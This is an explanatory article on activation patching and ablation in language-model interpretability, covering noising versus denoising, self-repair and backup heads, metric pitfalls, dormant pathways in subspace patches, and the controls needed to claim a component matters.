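*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one activation. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the same activation with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely. If the saved activation comes from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead, the same procedure locates where the model stores the language of the text.

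Patching finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts. The keys and values of attention sinks are nearly the same in every text, so inserting them from another prompt changes almost nothing, even in a model that fails without them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, but for patterns that supply a constant, patching alone would miss the model's dependence on them. The typical sign of such a constant is that zeroing it harms performance but replacing it with its average does not, although zeroing can also do harm simply because it produces unnatural activations.

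### Necessary and sufficient, total and direct

Patching can go in two directions. *Noising* inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behavior. *Denoising* inserts an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate the difference between noising and denoising. If a later component needs signals from two heads (an AND gate), noising either head breaks the behavior, but denoising only one head restores none of it. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), noising only one head has no effect, but denoising either head fully restores the behavior.

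Their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows another limit. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. The head is still necessary in an ordinary run, even though the neuron is sufficient in that experiment.

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the two quantities as follows, where Y is the output:

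total effect = Y(component replaced, later components recomputed) − Y(unedited)

direct effect = Y(component replaced, all other components held fixed) − Y(unedited)

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers use *path patching* to follow an indirect effect. It changes only what one chosen component receives from another.

### Two heads that each look useless

Suppose a model scores the right answer 4 units above the alternative. In the first circuit below, heads A and B send the same signal, and a later layer needs only one copy. In the second, A normally supplies the whole signal, and B is a backup that becomes active only when A's signal is missing and then replaces 70% of it.

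| Heads removed | Preference, shared signal | Preference, main head and backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the shared circuit, removing one head at a time makes each look useless, but the model fails when both are removed. Kadem and Zheng note that importance in such a case belongs to the combination rather than to either head. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs alone. Denoising requires fewer tests here, because restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the preference back to 4.

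Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a more exact test for two chosen components. It measures whether the effect of replacing B changes once A has been replaced:

T = Y(both replaced) − Y(A replaced, B held at its usual output) − Y(B replaced) + Y(unedited)

For the shared circuit, T = 0 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −4, so the effects are not additive. For the backup circuit, T = 0 − 0 − 4 + 4 = 0, because holding B at its usual output keeps it from compensating for the loss of A. The test detects how later layers combine two signals, but not how one head responds when another is removed. Comparing the result of removing A when B is free to change (2.8) with the result when B is held fixed (0) measures that response.

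### When other components compensate

Researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2, on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to" with "Anna". *Name mover* heads copy the right name to the output. When an experimenter removes one of them, the backup heads, which normally contribute little on this task, start copying the name.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they call the Hydra effect, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured the answer's *logit*, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the logit. Some of these changes were in other attention layers, and some were in late feed-forward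 blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

Ablation understates a layer's effect if a backup takes over, because the layer supplied its full effect in the ordinary run. But if a later block was already cancelling 70% of that effect, the layer's net contribution was only 30%, and ablation measures it correctly. Examining the later block before the ablation distinguishes the cases, since only a cancelling block is already active then.

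Cancellation of this kind is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. A striking vector in one layer's output may therefore be partly cancelled by the next layer.

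*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. It found compensation in several model families, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. In the paper's basic example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

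Some of this repair requires no backup at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector, and the model then rescales the vector, which enlarges everything that remains. If r is the factor by which the rescaling grows, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the rescaling factor r is 1.02, removing a head that had added 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

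The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, r exceeded 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit, even though the head had been contributing to that answer.

Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so self-repair seldom hides them completely, even when it removes a large fraction of their measured effect. Experimenters are more likely to wrongly leave out heads near the cutoff for importance.

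### Inputs and measures that miss an effect

A test also misses a component's function if none of the test inputs require that component, as with the Llama 2 7B head that contributes on code but not on Wikipedia. Averaging over all tokens can also hide an effect. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit on 2% of tokens and nothing elsewhere has an average effect of only 0.01. Rushing and Nanda therefore studied each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

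The measure may also be too coarse. Accuracy doesn't change if the top answer stays the same, and the same change in a token's logit can have a large or small effect on its probability, depending on where it started. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 20% to 65%, but raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric can determine whether patching detects a head. Two heads in GPT-2 work against the right name in the name task. In the corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, below the detection threshold of 0.027. Both heads were detected when Zhang and Nanda used the *logit difference*, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

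Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it can improve even when an edit restores nothing. A corrupted model usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so an edit that merely damages the model and makes all answers more equally likely also improves the logit difference. Checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately reveals this.

### When an edit breaks something else

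A large effect may come from damage to parts of the model that the experimenter did not mean to test. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by swapping a key word for a similar one and by adding random noise to its vector. In the name task, the name mover heads normally gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the repeated name for the other one made these heads attend just as sharply, but to the other name. Adding noise made them split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

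Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the heads that guide the name movers. This raised the logit difference to 1.04 when a swap had corrupted the input but only 0.49 when noise had, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted value and 1 is the clean one. The noise had apparently disrupted the name movers too, so the guiding heads looked less important than they are.

Noise can also make a component look more important. In a test of factual recall, the apparent peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable substitute exists, though they do not conclude that the higher peak is false.

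### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Even an edit that produces exactly the expected answer can do so by a route the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for patches that change an activation along only one direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input through h₃. Unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs. Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂. It does not change h₃, which carries the input to the output, so it only appears to have found where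 the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. The next table shows the percentage of the model's average preference for the right name that each patch removed.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
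|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at one token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the residual stream, replacing the whole activation and replacing only the trained direction have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, replacing a single direction has a large effect, but replacing everything in the block has none of the desired effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction combines a part that varies with the prompt but cannot affect the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally dormant.

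Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test in the table's third row to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. After they discard the part of the h₃ direction that cannot affect the output, a patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

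Wu and colleagues do not rescale the remaining vector to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of that length. With the shorter vector rescaled, the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output both directions leave the same remainder. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, though for a different reason than the one they give. In GPT-2 the test can be informative, because the block has 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs.

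They also argue that finding a direction that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 92% right, amounts to finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own. Both points are fair, but the comparison with the whole block is stronger evidence than either. The main alternative explanation is that the block contains two real signals that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.

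Nobody can directly check which pathway a successful patch used in an ordinary model. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had relied on them. When the planted pathways drove units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful distributed alignment search (DAS) patches on a gendered-pronoun task got most of their effect from a planted pathway.

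To guard against misleading patches, researchers often check whether a patched activation lies close to activations from ordinary runs. On the pronoun task, two such distance measures were worse than chance at finding the misleading patches. Liu and Chen did better by limiting each neuron in later layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. But this method was unreliable when each neuron of the planted pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

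In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, when no pathways had been planted, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, after Liu and Chen had prevented distributed alignment search (DAS) from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Dormant pathways therefore seem to be a risk mainly when an experimenter searches for a direction that works, and less so when the experimenter patches a whole component.

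### Controls for both kinds of error

Editing a matched random component shows how much any similar edit would change the output. The edits should match in size as well as number, which many controls in earlier experiments did not, and they should also match in depth. Kadu and colleagues compared heads from the name task, in layers 7 and 8, with control heads in layers 0 to 3. Most effects in the control heads were also too close to the numerical noise of the computation to measure. They therefore left the comparison unresolved. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that experimenters often fail to state the replacement value, the measure and the set of inputs, though each can change the result.

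An untrained network is the right control for a method that finds patterns. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which examined methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Some popular methods gave results that did not depend on whether the classifier had been trained, so those results cannot be evidence of anything it learned.

Patrawala and colleagues used this kind of control for their canceling layers. The pattern was missing early in training and grew later, so it does not follow from the architecture alone. They also compared it with chance. The cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 1/64, so a value below −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. But real layers don't write in random directions. When Patrawala and colleagues drew vectors independently from each layer's actual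 outputs, a typical case was only about three standard deviations out.

A claim that an edit does nothing needs an equivalence margin (the largest change that counts as negligible), as in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, and the whole uncertainty interval must lie inside it. The margin should also be hard to meet. In a first round of tests, Kadu and colleagues found that the effect of a name mover stayed nearly the same when they altered a head that guides it. The typical discrepancy was 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect. For the replication, they set an absolute margin of 0.10 logits, over ten times the earlier discrepancy. They acknowledge that their second margin, 1% of the range of the name mover's effect, was more informative.

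The replication used 24 new prompts and met both margins for all eight sentence patterns. New inputs are especially important for anything an experimenter has trained or selected. Wu and colleagues criticize a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues for training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer. A direction that also works for other facts is better evidence that the model uses it to recall facts.

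### Can researchers single out one explanation?

Good controls can show that a component matters but still leave several possible explanations of how it works. Kadu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the claim that mechanistic explanations are not unique. Liu and Chen cite a broader result by Sutter and colleagues, that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow a sufficiently flexible mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps.

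Part of the problem is a lack of data. Let a be 1 if head A is removed and 0 otherwise, and define b likewise for head B. The hypotheses "the loss is 0" and "the loss is 4ab" agree whenever at least one head is in place, so removing one head at a time cannot distinguish them, however often it is done. Kadu and colleagues generalize this to components that influence each other linearly and to formulas with terms up to the third degree. Changing one component at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of that set of formulas untested when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

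Results from real models are less clear-cut. In all 185 runs on three language models, single patches gave at least some information about every formula in the set. But in 171 of those runs, patching both components together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Testing more combinations of edits can therefore rule out many rival explanations.

Other ambiguities remain no matter what data is collected. Wu and colleagues observe that in a network that computes x − x + x, either of the two added copies of the input can count as the one that reaches the output. They consider it normal for both descriptions to be valid. Makelov and colleagues agree about their own small network, where rotating the hidden units swaps the genuine and misleading directions. But they object that in a real transformer, the rotation would have to mix units from different components,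 which makes the second description much less natural.

The dispute affects claims about what a component computes more than claims about whether it matters. If removing a head lowers accuracy on a set of questions by 10 points, and removing similar heads lowers it by 1, that result holds however the mechanism is explained. But the claim that the head detects the repeated name is one of several interpretations until experiments rule out the others.

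### From "looks important" to "is needed"

A claim about a circuit needs more than one experiment to support it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the evidence as strong when patching restores the behavior, ablating the circuit removes it, a simplified version of the circuit still produces it, and the results hold on examples not used to find the circuit. The table applies the same idea to a single pattern, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

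| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The pattern looks important | It stands out in a plot |
| Training produced it | It is missing or much weaker in an untrained copy of the model |
| It contains certain information | A simple classifier can read the information from it on new inputs |
| It can change the output | Editing it changes the output more than a matched random edit does |
| The model uses its information | Values from a matched prompt shift the answer as predicted, and later layers stay within their normal range |
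| It is sufficient to restore this behavior in a corrupted run | Restoring it alone brings the behavior back on new inputs |
| It is needed for this behavior on these inputs | Removing it harms the behavior with several natural replacements and on new inputs, while matched controls do much less harm |
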